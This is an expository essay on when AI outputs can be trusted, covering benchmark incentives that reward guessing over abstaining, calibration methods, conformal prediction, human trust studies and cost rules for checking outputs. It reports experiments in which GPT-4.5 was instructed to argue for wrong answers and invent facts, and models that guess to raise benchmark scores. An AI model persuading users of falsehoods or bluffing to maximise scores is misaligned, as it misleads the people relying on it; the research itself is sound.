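A model can also flag a likely failure by declining to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

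Part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation concerns the initial training on large amounts of text. A model can learn spelling from regular patterns, but nothing about a person's name predicts that person's birthday. Under simplified assumptions, they show that a model's error rate on such facts after this stage should be at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

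Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead, but most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. Any guess that might be correct therefore scores higher on average than abstaining, even a random guess at a birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit.

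They propose telling the model to answer only if its chance of being right is above a stated threshold t, and charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when q is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50 percent, 3 points for 75 percent and 9 points for 90 percent. (The 2025 paper gives 2 points for 75 percent, which is a slip.)

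The later *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), illustrates the problem with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6 percent correctly and 76.8 percent wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 percent correctly and 20.8 percent wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini was more accurate, but it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. If each correct answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −5. When the prompt said that only correct answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini nearly always guessed and was slightly more accurate than o4-mini.

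OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on this test, so developers can resist the incentive to favor guessing. Still, the comparison shows how an improvement that many users would want can lower a model's headline score.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple check on four larger models. Each model answered a question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. The check lowered accuracy for all four, for example from 71 to 61 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. The published scores also allow an estimate of coverage and risk, to within a point or two:

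| Model | Questions answered, without and with the check | Wrong among those answered, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% → 70% | 28% → 13% |
| GPT-5 | 93% → 56% | 47% → 25% |
| Grok 4 | 96% → 51% | 49% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% → 54% | 45% → 37% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, but when the prompts stated the scoring rule, it improved every model's score at every penalty above 0, up to 9. Scores also improved at zero penalty, but there the researchers replaced the check with a different step, in which the model picked the better of its two answers.

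### Stating a penalty and training with one

The proposal assumes that models can act on a stated penalty. In Kalai and colleagues' test, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found an even weaker response to penalties. They gave 11 leading models arithmetic, medical and science questions and said a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1 percent of the time while getting more than 10 percent of answers wrong. The difference may come from the questions, since a model may have clearer signs of ignorance about an obscure politician's dates than of an error in a calculation it has just completed.

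High penalties also magnify errors in the answer key. If 2 percent of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly loses an average of 2 points per question at a penalty of 100, and scores lower than one that never answers. The arithmetic questions came from GSM8K, in which Vendrow and colleagues found many faulty items, so some of the apparent recklessness on that set may have been due to errors in the test.

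Penalizing a model's errors during training has a much stronger effect than telling it that errors will be penalized. Mohamadi and colleagues trained small models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and a fixed penalty for an error. On competition mathematics, a model trained without a penalty gave 11.4 percent wrong answers. A penalty of 1 cut this to 6.25 percent, and the model still solved 87.6 percent of the problems, only about a point fewer than before. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75 percent, but the model abstained on 34 percent of the problems and solved only about 63 percent.

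Too large a penalty for wrong answers can make a model useless. On logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on everything. *KARL* (2026) describes a similar "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of attempts at a question contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining scores higher in these groups, so the model may settle on it before learning to find correct answers.

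A single model that adjusts to each user's threshold is harder to train. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces an earlier failure to a step in a common training method, which divides the rewards for a group of attempts by their spread. If half the attempts in a group are wrong and half are abstentions, the abstentions count as +1 after that step and the wrong answers as −1, whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9, so the size of the penalty has no effect.

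Without that step, and with some changes to keep training stable, one small model did learn to respond to the threshold. As the requested accuracy rose from 10 to 90 percent, its abstention rate rose from about 19 to 49 percent, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 percent, still about nine points short of the 90 percent target. The results show that such training is possible, but these are small research models, and current commercial models may not behave this way.

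### Stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement

Confidence scores can come from a model's own statement, its token probabilities, or agreement among several answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating these sources as interchangeable, because a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated statements, or the reverse. Users mostly see the statements, and confident wording can affect how much they trust an answer.

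Token probabilities are available without asking the model another question, but they measure the probability of an exact string of words. If a model splits its probability between "Queens, New York" and "New York City" as Feynman's birthplace, each answer looks doubtful although both are correct. Long answers also have low probabilities just because they contain more tokens. Testers can instead show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token "True".

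The way confidence is measured matters a good deal. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested a small DeepSeek model on school science questions. The calibration error was 0.58 using the total probability of the answer, 0.38 using the average probability per token, and 0.34 using the true-or-false question. A claim that token probabilities are better or worse than stated confidence therefore means little without the exact method.

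*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o made fewer errors when its confidence, measured by adjusted token probabilities, was higher. Across groups of questions sorted by confidence, the correlation between confidence and error rate was −0.97. GPT-4o also abstained more often when its confidence was low, and was equally likely to abstain or answer at 77 percent confidence. But many individual errors can have high confidence even when group averages correlate almost perfectly, so the correlation doesn't show how many failures a confidence-based flag would catch.

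A model's internal activity can also contain information about likely errors that its statements leave out. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which models' stated confidence was near chance at predicting errors, while simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on the same items.

Training may be one reason models state their confidence poorly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that training models only on whether answers are right often worsens their calibration, and that adding a Brier score to the reward improves it. Even after calibration training, models may be less well calibrated on new kinds of questions. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a different training method cut the error of an agreement-based confidence score from 18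 to 10 points on familiar types of question and from 31 to 18 on unfamiliar ones.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared the main sources using GPT-4.1-mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement correlated most strongly with correctness, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the true-or-false method, but stated confidence gave the best risk–coverage curve. With only 50 questions, these differences could all be due to chance. On hard competition mathematics, every source was weak, and the researchers concluded that none was reliable enough to use alone.

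Checking whether a model's answers agree can reveal errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time and gives the same wrong answer otherwise. Two attempts will disagree half the time, and both will be wrong only a quarter of the time. But if the model gives the same wrong answer on every attempt, a hundred samples will all agree, and the check will rate that answer as highly confident. Checking for agreement therefore detects what Hägele and colleagues call variance, but not what they call bias.

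Kalai and colleagues' two-answer check shows how common such errors can be. The check cut wrong answers by about two thirds for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and by about one third for Claude Opus 4.5. Some of the wrong answers that remained may have passed because the model misjudged whether its two answers matched, but most were probably mistakes it made twice.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that these repeated errors were just as common in larger models, or more so. Four common error-detection methods, including some that don't rely on agreement, did poorly on them. A detector that also used a second model did better, presumably because the second model didn't always share the first one's mistakes.

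### What conformal prediction guarantees

None of these scores comes with a guaranteed error rate, but *conformal prediction*, a family of statistical methods, can turn any confidence score into a rule that has one. A 2024 paper by Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues uses these methods to decide when a language model should abstain.

Suppose a company wants no more than 2 percent of all requests to result in a wrong answer that reaches a customer. It runs the model on 999 requests with known answers and sorts the outputs by confidence. It then lowers the confidence threshold for release as far as it can without letting more than 19 wrong outputs through. The limit is 19 because the method counts the next, unseen output as if it were a released error:

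(19 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 2 percent

If the new request comes from the same mix as the test requests, it is equally likely to be any one of the 1,000, so the chance that it produces a released error is at most 2 percent. This holds for any model and any confidence score, even a bad one.

Conformal prediction sets the threshold for withholding outputs, but the number of useful answers left depends on how well the confidence score separates failures from good answers. If the model fails on 5 percent of requests and its confidence is no better than random, the company has to withhold about 60 percent of outputs to meet the 2 percent limit. With the flag that caught 30 of 50 failures, it would have to withhold only about 10 percent.

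The guarantee is also an average over requests and possible test samples, so the risk on a particular item can be higher than 2 percent. If 95 percent of requests are emails and 5 percent are tax questions, a model could release no bad emails and give wrong answers to 40 percent of the tax questions, and the overall rate would still be 2 percent. The limit is also a share of all requests, including those whose answers are withheld, so the failure rate among released answers can be higher. If the mix of requests changes or the developer updates the model, the guarantee doesn't hold until the company tests again.

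A company can set a separate threshold for tax questions, which gives a separate average for that group, if it has enough tax questions with known answers. The average for all questions can be very different from the average for one group. The larger model that He and colleagues trained, which had no conformal guarantee, fell short of its accuracy targets by an average of only 0.1 percentage points when they pooled all eight benchmarks. It fell short by 37 points on one of the eight, SimpleQA-Verified, which asks obscure factual questions.

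## How people come to trust too much or too little

Most users never see a measured failure rate or a tested confidence score. They judge how much to trust a model by the outputs they have already read and by how good each new one looks. This can lead them to accept bad outputs or to give up a useful tool.

### What fifty good outputs show

Suppose someone has used a model to write 50 similar emails, checked them all and found no disqualifying errors. To turn this record into an expected failure rate, the user needs a starting assumption, called a *prior*. A uniform prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely beforehand. After n outputs with k failures, it gives

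expected failure rate = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

If every failure rate is equally likely at the start and emails fail independently, the expected failure rate after 50 good emails is 1/52, or about 1.9 percent. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate r at which (1 − r)⁵¹ = 0.05, or about 5.7 percent. The chance that the next 50 emails will also be free of failures is 51/101, just over half.

A clean record is weak evidence about rare errors. A model that fails once in 10,000 emails will write 50 good ones in a row 99.5 percent of the time, and a model that fails once in 200 will do so 78 percent of the time. The user sees the same record in both cases, although one model fails 50 times as often. Under a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely at the start, 50 good emails leave only a 5 percent chance that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

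The uniform prior is probably too pessimistic for a current model writing emails. But someone who had already seen 98 good emails would expect a failure rate of 1 percent, and 50 more good ones would lower it only to about 0.7 percent.

These figures also apply only to tasks like the ones in the record. If 45 of the 50 outputs had been emails and five had been answers to tax questions, the expected failure rate on tax questions would be 1/7, or 14 percent, with an upper bound of 39 percent. For a kind of task the user has never tried, the record helps only if success on the recorded tasks predicts success on the new one.

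These estimates also assume that the user recognized every failure. A user who notices only half of them should roughly double both the expected failure rate and the upper bound.

### Guessing from one answer to the next

Users have to guess whether a model that does well or badly on one task will do the same on another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such guesses about questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The survey didn't name any model.

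Nobody changed their estimate for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers concentrated on pairs where a change was likely. They then trained a small language model to predict when people would change their estimates. It predicted a change 46 percent of the time after a wrong answer and 32 percent of the time after a right one.

Vafa and colleagues used these predictions to compare eight models, from the small Alpaca 7B to GPT-4, by how well their results matched what people would expect. GPT-4 matched best for users who rely on a model whenever they think it has at least an even chance of being right, but worst for users who demand 99 percent confidence. The researchers conclude that larger models can induce false confidence.

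The evidence for that ranking is weak. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and Alpaca 0.392, based on 500 sampled pairs. However, at the 99 percent setting the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and roughly equals people's average doubt that the model would get them right. For all eight models, people would therefore have put the chance of a correct answer at about 60 percent on questions the model failed. GPT-4 could answer more questions, but people were no better at predicting which ones it would miss.

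A model can therefore do more harm than a weaker one even if it correctly answers every question that the weaker one does. In an example from the same paper, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. People will use the weaker model only for arithmetic, where it makes no errors. If they conclude that the stronger model can do all mathematics and ask it equally often about all three subjects, a third of its answers will be wrong.

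People trust models too much or too little partly because they judge them as they would judge a person. In *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024), ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82 percent of 414 school mathematics problems, compared with 67 percent for the average person, and its errors had no relation to how hard people found a problem. The 911 participants who predicted its results still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard, though only about half as strongly as another group did when predicting the results of a randomly chosen person. They also lowered their expectations more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one, and raised them more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one.

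In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf. Their predictions were closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

### What an explanation conveys

Most answers come with some explanation, but it may do little to help readers tell correct answers from wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. With the models' ordinary explanations, people's estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' own token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so they contained information about likely errors that was missing from the explanations.

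In a second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. People were more confident in answers with long explanations, which had a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, than in answers with short ones of 24 to 34 words. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC for this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

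When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the model's wording matched its internal confidence, participants' estimates of its accuracy were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, though, perhaps because someone who correctly doubts an answer may still not know the right one. Across these experiments, participants agreed with the model 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions.

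The study probably exaggerates how much people overestimate models in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63 percent right. Participants had no reason to expect such hard questions.

### Consultants and a misleading spreadsheet

Professional knowledge doesn't always protect people from misplaced trust. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half of them developed an idea for a new shoe, a task GPT-4 could do well. Those with access to GPT-4 finished 12 percent more of the work, were 25 percent faster and produced better results.

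The other 373 consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that seemed complete and notes from interviews with company insiders. The notes contained details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to give the wrong answer if a consultant simply gave it the files and instructions.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training in its use |
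|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence, from 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The training consisted of videos and documents about writing effective prompts. It may have made consultants rely on GPT-4 more, but the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could also be due to chance.

The coherence scores came from graders who didn't know the correct answer. By the study's estimates, wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored about 7, while correct ones written without it scored about 6. A manager who judged these recommendations by their coherence would often have preferred the wrong one.

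Dell'Acqua and colleagues used a single task they designed to make GPT-4 fail, so the loss of accuracy doesn't show how AI affects consultants' normal work. They tested a version of GPT-4 from April 2023, and a current model might well use the interview notes correctly. The experiment is better evidence about the consultants, many of whom accepted a wrong analysis in their own field.

### Trust without feedback

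More recent experiments have tested whether people learn to distrust a bad model as they use it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. The students then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student. In the fifth, about a question the student had been unsure of, it always disagreed with the student.

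In one experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In another they didn't.

| GPT-4.5's record in the first four conversations | Persuaded in the fifth, with feedback | Persuaded in the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

In one experiment, students who got no feedback found a model that had been wrong four times out of four as persuasive as one that had always been right. Their trust didn't grow with use, because it was already high in the first conversation. With feedback, trust fell, but less than the evidence justified. With a uniform prior, four wrong answers in four attempts imply a success rate of one in six, yet 61 percent of students still switched to the model's answer. The researchers estimated that about 40 percent would have switched by chance, because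 the students were so unsure.

A third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. It ended with a question that each student had already answered correctly and with high confidence (95 percent on average). With feedback, GPT-4.5 persuaded 67 percent of students to abandon the right answer if the model had always been right before, and 21 percent if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

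These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the model had instructions to persuade and permission to invent facts. A chatbot without those instructions may defend its mistakes less skilfully. But the model's instructions were the same with and without feedback, so they can't explain why only students with feedback learned. In the first two experiments, the students had a written warning that the adviser might be wrong and an instruction to think critically.

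### Why rare errors get past a careful reader

Someone who checks every output gets feedback on the errors they catch. But people check less when errors are rarer. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarizes decades of automation research in which operators monitored a system less as its failure rate fell. This saves effort and is reasonable up to a point.

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer can raise the share people miss from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent. The usual explanation is that people see rare targets about as well as common ones but demand stronger evidence before reporting them.

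A simple model shows how this works. Suppose a checker forms an impression of how suspicious each output is, on a scale where good outputs average 0 and failures average 2.5, and both vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. The checker flags everything above some threshold. If p is the share of outputs that are failures, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes in total is

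threshold = 1.25 + ln((1 − p)/p) / 2.5

| Share of outputs that are failures | Failures missed | Good outputs flagged | Missed failures per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 11% | 53 |
| 10% | 36% | 1.7% | 36 |
| 1% | 72% | 0.1% | 7 |

The checker can tell failures from good outputs equally well in every row. When failures are rare, most suspicious-looking outputs are fine, so a higher threshold for flagging them avoids many false alarms but lets a few more failures through. As the model's failure rate falls tenfold, from 10 percent to 1 percent, the number of failures that get through falls only fivefold.

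That threshold suits a checker who considers a false alarm as bad as a miss. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold at a 1 percent failure rate is the same as at a 50 percent rate when the two errors are equally bad. The checker would then miss only 11 percent of failures but also flag 11 percent of good outputs.

Checkers may miss rare failures more because their attention lapses than because their threshold for flagging an output is too high. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If so, asking checkers to flag more outputs would help less than keeping their attention on the task.

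The effect also occurs in experts such as radiologists and airport security officers, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes. A second checker may not help much. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that people who see the same low rate of targets can develop the same bias, so they tend to miss the same ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including pairs of searchers and forced slower responses. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, but this also increased false alarms.

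Feedback can make the low-prevalence effect worse. Caruso and colleagues cite several studies in which people became reluctant to report rare targets only when they learned the result of each decision. Feedback helped in the experiments on GPT-4.5, but the adviser there was either often wrong or always right. Someone who gets feedback while checking a model that fails once in 100 outputs is told almost every time that the output was fine, and comes to expect this.

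Nearly all of this research used images such as X-rays and luggage scans. Reading a contract is a different task, so the percentages may not apply there.

Failures in a language model's text are also hard to recognize from the writing. Spelling mistakes and muddled sentences in a colleague's report often go with careless thinking, and people learn to treat them as warnings. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) argues that developers train models to produce what readers prefer, so the text is fluent and confident even when the content is wrong. A human expert who sounded equally sure and was often wrong would eventually lose credibility.

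Without such warnings, failures and good outputs are much closer together on the checker's scale. The gap of 2.5 in the example corresponds to an AUROC of 0.96. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study had an AUROC of about 0.59, which corresponds to a gap of only about 0.3. If 10 percent of outputs were failures, a checker with a gap that small would make the fewest mistakes by accepting nearly every output.

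How people read a model's output also affects how much they trust it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which 77 people used a language model that the researchers had loaded with plausible false information. Those who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs without first understanding the task. Some accepted false information even after hesitating over it.

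### Giving up on a useful tool

People can also trust a model too little. Dietvorst and colleagues described *algorithm aversion* in 2015, before modern chatbots existed. According to a summary in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), people stopped using simple forecasting and decision tools after seeing even minor mistakes, and judged the tools more harshly than they judged a human adviser.

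A visible mistake should change a user's estimate of a tool's reliability more than another success does. After 50 good outputs, one failure raises the expected failure rate from 1.9 to 3.8 percent, while one more good output lowers it by less than 0.04 percentage points. But the tool may still be better than the alternative after a failure. A user who drops it for a method that fails 10 percent of the time has overreacted, unless the tool's failures are much more severe.

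Anthis and colleagues showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five errors. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

The uniform-prior formula gives the tool expected success rates of 83, 67 and 50 percent, which would make the chance worth about 42, 33 and 25 cents. Participants undervalued the best tool the most, and their bids fell by only 6 cents from the best tool to the worst, when the evidence justified a fall of about 17. The comparison is rough, because success also depended on the participants' own prompts and cautious people bid less for any gamble. Still, participants didn't abandon the tool after seeing errors, though they bid too little for it when it made few. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports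 the same pattern for older automated aids, which people use more as reliability improves, but by less than the improvement warrants.

Algorithm aversion may also be weaker for chatbots than for the tools Dietvorst and colleagues studied. In a fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed advice from a language model 83 percent of the time and advice from other people 65 percent of the time. A record of good advice helped the language model more than it helped the human advisers.

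Some mistakes drive people away disproportionately. In a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real examples of wrong answers. Half saw mistakes that a person might make, such as answering a question about which brand of car seat to buy with advice on where to install it. The other half saw stranger mistakes, such as answering the same question with information about baby food. A separate group of parents had rated both kinds of answer as equally useless.

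After seeing the chatbot Dewey make understandable mistakes, 49 percent of parents chose a link to it over a link to articles, compared with 39 percent of those who saw strange mistakes. About 3.3 percent of the first group and 1.3 percent of the second went on to use it, but those are only about 15 and six people. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the parents who turned away were mostly giving up a good tool. A strange answer is also less dangerous than an understandable mistake in one respect, because no parent would take it for advice about car seat brands.

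### Easy, hard and unfamiliar tasks

On easy tasks, people can often recognize an error if they look for one. In the first two experiments with GPT-4.5, students began with questions they were very confident about. When GPT-4.5 disagreed with them in the first conversation, it persuaded 84 percent if it was arguing for the correct answer and 57 percent if it was arguing for the wrong one. Their knowledge protected them somewhat, but far from enough. The checkers in Zhou and colleagues' study also accepted wrong answers to easy questions.

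People who do notice an error on an easy task may read too much into it, as they did with ChatGPT 3.5's results in mathematics. But the participants who bid for the diagram tool offered about the same amount whether its errors were on the simplest diagrams (23 cents) or the most complex ones (25 cents). They had seen ten attempts and a summary of the score, while Dreyfuss and Raux's participants revised their estimates after a single result. A surprising mistake probably matters less to people who also know how many attempts succeeded.

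Success on hard tasks creates the opposite danger, because people assume that easy tasks will go well too. Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 participants assign 60 mathematics problems either to ChatGPT 3.5 or to a person, and showed them each result. The model solved 66 percent of the problems in both an easy set and a hard set, while people solved 78 percent of the easy set and 23 percent of the hard one. The best policy was to give the model only the hard set, and the two sets had different colours to make this easier to learn.

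When the model had a name and typed out its answers like a person, 34 percent of participants ended up choosing it for both sets. When the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box", only 15 percent did, and the share who chose the best policy rose from 55 to 73 percent. The researchers picked the problems to make overuse likely, so 34 percent isn't a typical rate. The comparison suggests that people are more likely to expect a chatbot to have human strengths and weaknesses when it acts like a person.

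On unfamiliar tasks, users can't rely on their own knowledge or on a relevant track record. When students were unsure of their answers, GPT-4.5 was no less persuasive when it argued for the wrong answer than for the right one. With feedback, it persuaded them in 82 percent of cases when arguing for the wrong answer and 76 percent when arguing for the right one, a difference that could be due to chance. People often consult a chatbot because they don't know the answer, and any correction may come too late to teach them anything. Someone who follows bad pension advice may not discover a shortfall for 20 years, and will then have trouble telling whether the advice or the stock market caused it.

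## When to use, check or decline an output

People who can't tell good outputs from bad ones by appearance can still decide sensibly whether to use, check or decline them. The decision depends on how often the outputs fail, how much harm a failure does, how much work a check takes, and how many failures it catches.

### The checking rule

Suppose an output contains a disqualifying error with probability p, and using it with the error causes a loss L. The expected cost of using the output unchecked is p × L. If a check costs c and finds a share d of the errors, the expected cost with checking is

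c + (1 − d) × p × L

Checking is therefore cheaper when

c < d × p × L

The right-hand side is the average loss that a check prevents.

Suppose a company's model makes errors in 2 percent of outputs, and a check costs $20 of staff time and finds 70 percent of the errors. If an error costs $5,000, an unchecked output has an expected cost of $100, and checking lowers that to $20 + 0.3 × $100 = $50. If an error costs $500, checking raises the expected cost from $10 to $23. Checking lowers the expected cost only when an error costs more than about $1,430.

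Sometimes neither option is worth it. If each output saves the company $40 of work, the company should decline any output whose expected cost is above $40 even after a check:

| Loss from an error | Expected cost, unchecked | Expected cost, checked | Best choice if the output saves $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $10 | $23 | Use it unchecked |
| $2,500 | $50 | $35 | Check it |
| $5,000 | $100 | $50 | Decline it and do the work another way |

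These figures assume that fixing a detected error costs nothing. If fixing it costs r, the rule becomes c < d × p × (L − r).

The rule adapts the cost-loss model, which meteorologists have long used to value forecasts. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies it to AI answers and assumes a perfect reviewer, who should check whenever p is greater than c/L. Real reviewers miss errors and can introduce new ones. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for both by using the error rate that remains after review. If the company's reviewer misses 30 percent of errors and introduces an error into one good output in 50, the failure rate rises from 2 to about 2.6 percent, so checking does harm even if it is free.

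*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that a company with too few reviewers should start with the outputs where a check saves the most money. These aren't always the outputs most likely to be wrong. A 1 percent chance of a $5,000 error has an expected cost of $50, while a 10 percent chance of a $100 error has an expected cost of $10.

### How long to check, and what happens when p is wrong

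A reviewer also has to decide when to stop looking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, assumes that a reviewer who looks steadily at a bad draft takes five minutes on average to find the error. Repairing it takes 10 minutes, and missing it costs 600. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the chance that the draft still contains an unnoticed error is above

5 / (600 − 10) ≈ 0.85 percent

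If 10 percent of drafts have an error, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft. If 1 percent do, the reviewer should spend less than a minute. In both cases, about 0.85 percent of drafts go out with an error. Until the model's own error rate falls below 0.85 percent, improving the model saves checking time but doesn't reduce the share of drafts that go out with an error. Below that rate, the reviewer should stop checking, and further improvements to the model do reduce that share.

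A wrong estimate of p can lead to a bad decision even if the reviewer applies the rule correctly. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short briefs containing nine financial figures against company filings. The prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as 10 hours lost, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5 percent of drafts had an error, and 30 percent did. When the prompt gave the true rate, no errors got through. When it gave a rate of 3 percent, the model looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. On average, the reduced checking saved 21 minutes per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors.

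The errors in that test were planted. Claude Haiku 5.5, the model that normally wrote the drafts, made no errors in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below 2.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. At the prices in the prompt, the company could have skipped the review.

The detection rate d can also fall as p falls, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In the previous section's example, the checker found 64 percent of failures when 10 percent of outputs were bad, but only 28 percent when 1 percent were. A tenfold drop in the failure rate therefore reduces the loss that a check prevents 23-fold, from 0.064 × L to 0.0028 × L. A company that measured its reviewers' detection rate with an older, worse model would overestimate the value of checking a new one.

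### Likely failures and cheap checks

It is more useful to ask how likely a model is to fail at a task and how easily a person can verify the result than to ask how hard the task is for a person, because that difficulty is a poor guide to both.

| | Cheap to check | Expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure unlikely** | A two-line email confirming a meeting | A long table of figures copied from reports |
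| **Failure likely** | A formal proof of a difficult theorem | Advice on whether to buy a rival company |

The email takes a few seconds to read, so the sender may as well check it.

A formal proof is hard to write but easy to check. The model writes it in a language such as Lean, and a program verifies every step. Even if 99 attempts in 100 fail, the failures waste only computing time. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they had in mind, which is usually much quicker than following the proof.

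Proofs in ordinary prose are much harder to verify automatically. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports tests with gpt-oss-120b, a deliberately weak checker, set to reject at most 5 percent of valid solutions. On problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, the checker couldn't reject any invalid solutions when it made a single judgement per solution. It rejected 38 percent of them by a vote among 16 judgements, and 70 percent with OSVerify, a method that first proposes specific errors and then checks each one. OSVerify relies on the idea, explained in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), that confirming a particular error can be easier than finding one.

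Checking a table of copied figures is slow, even though the copying is easy. If a table has 400 figures and the model has a 0.1 percent chance of getting each one wrong, the chance of at least one error is 33 percent. Comparing every figure with its source takes over an hour at ten seconds each. If the table contains one error, a random check of 40 figures has only a 10 percent chance of finding it.

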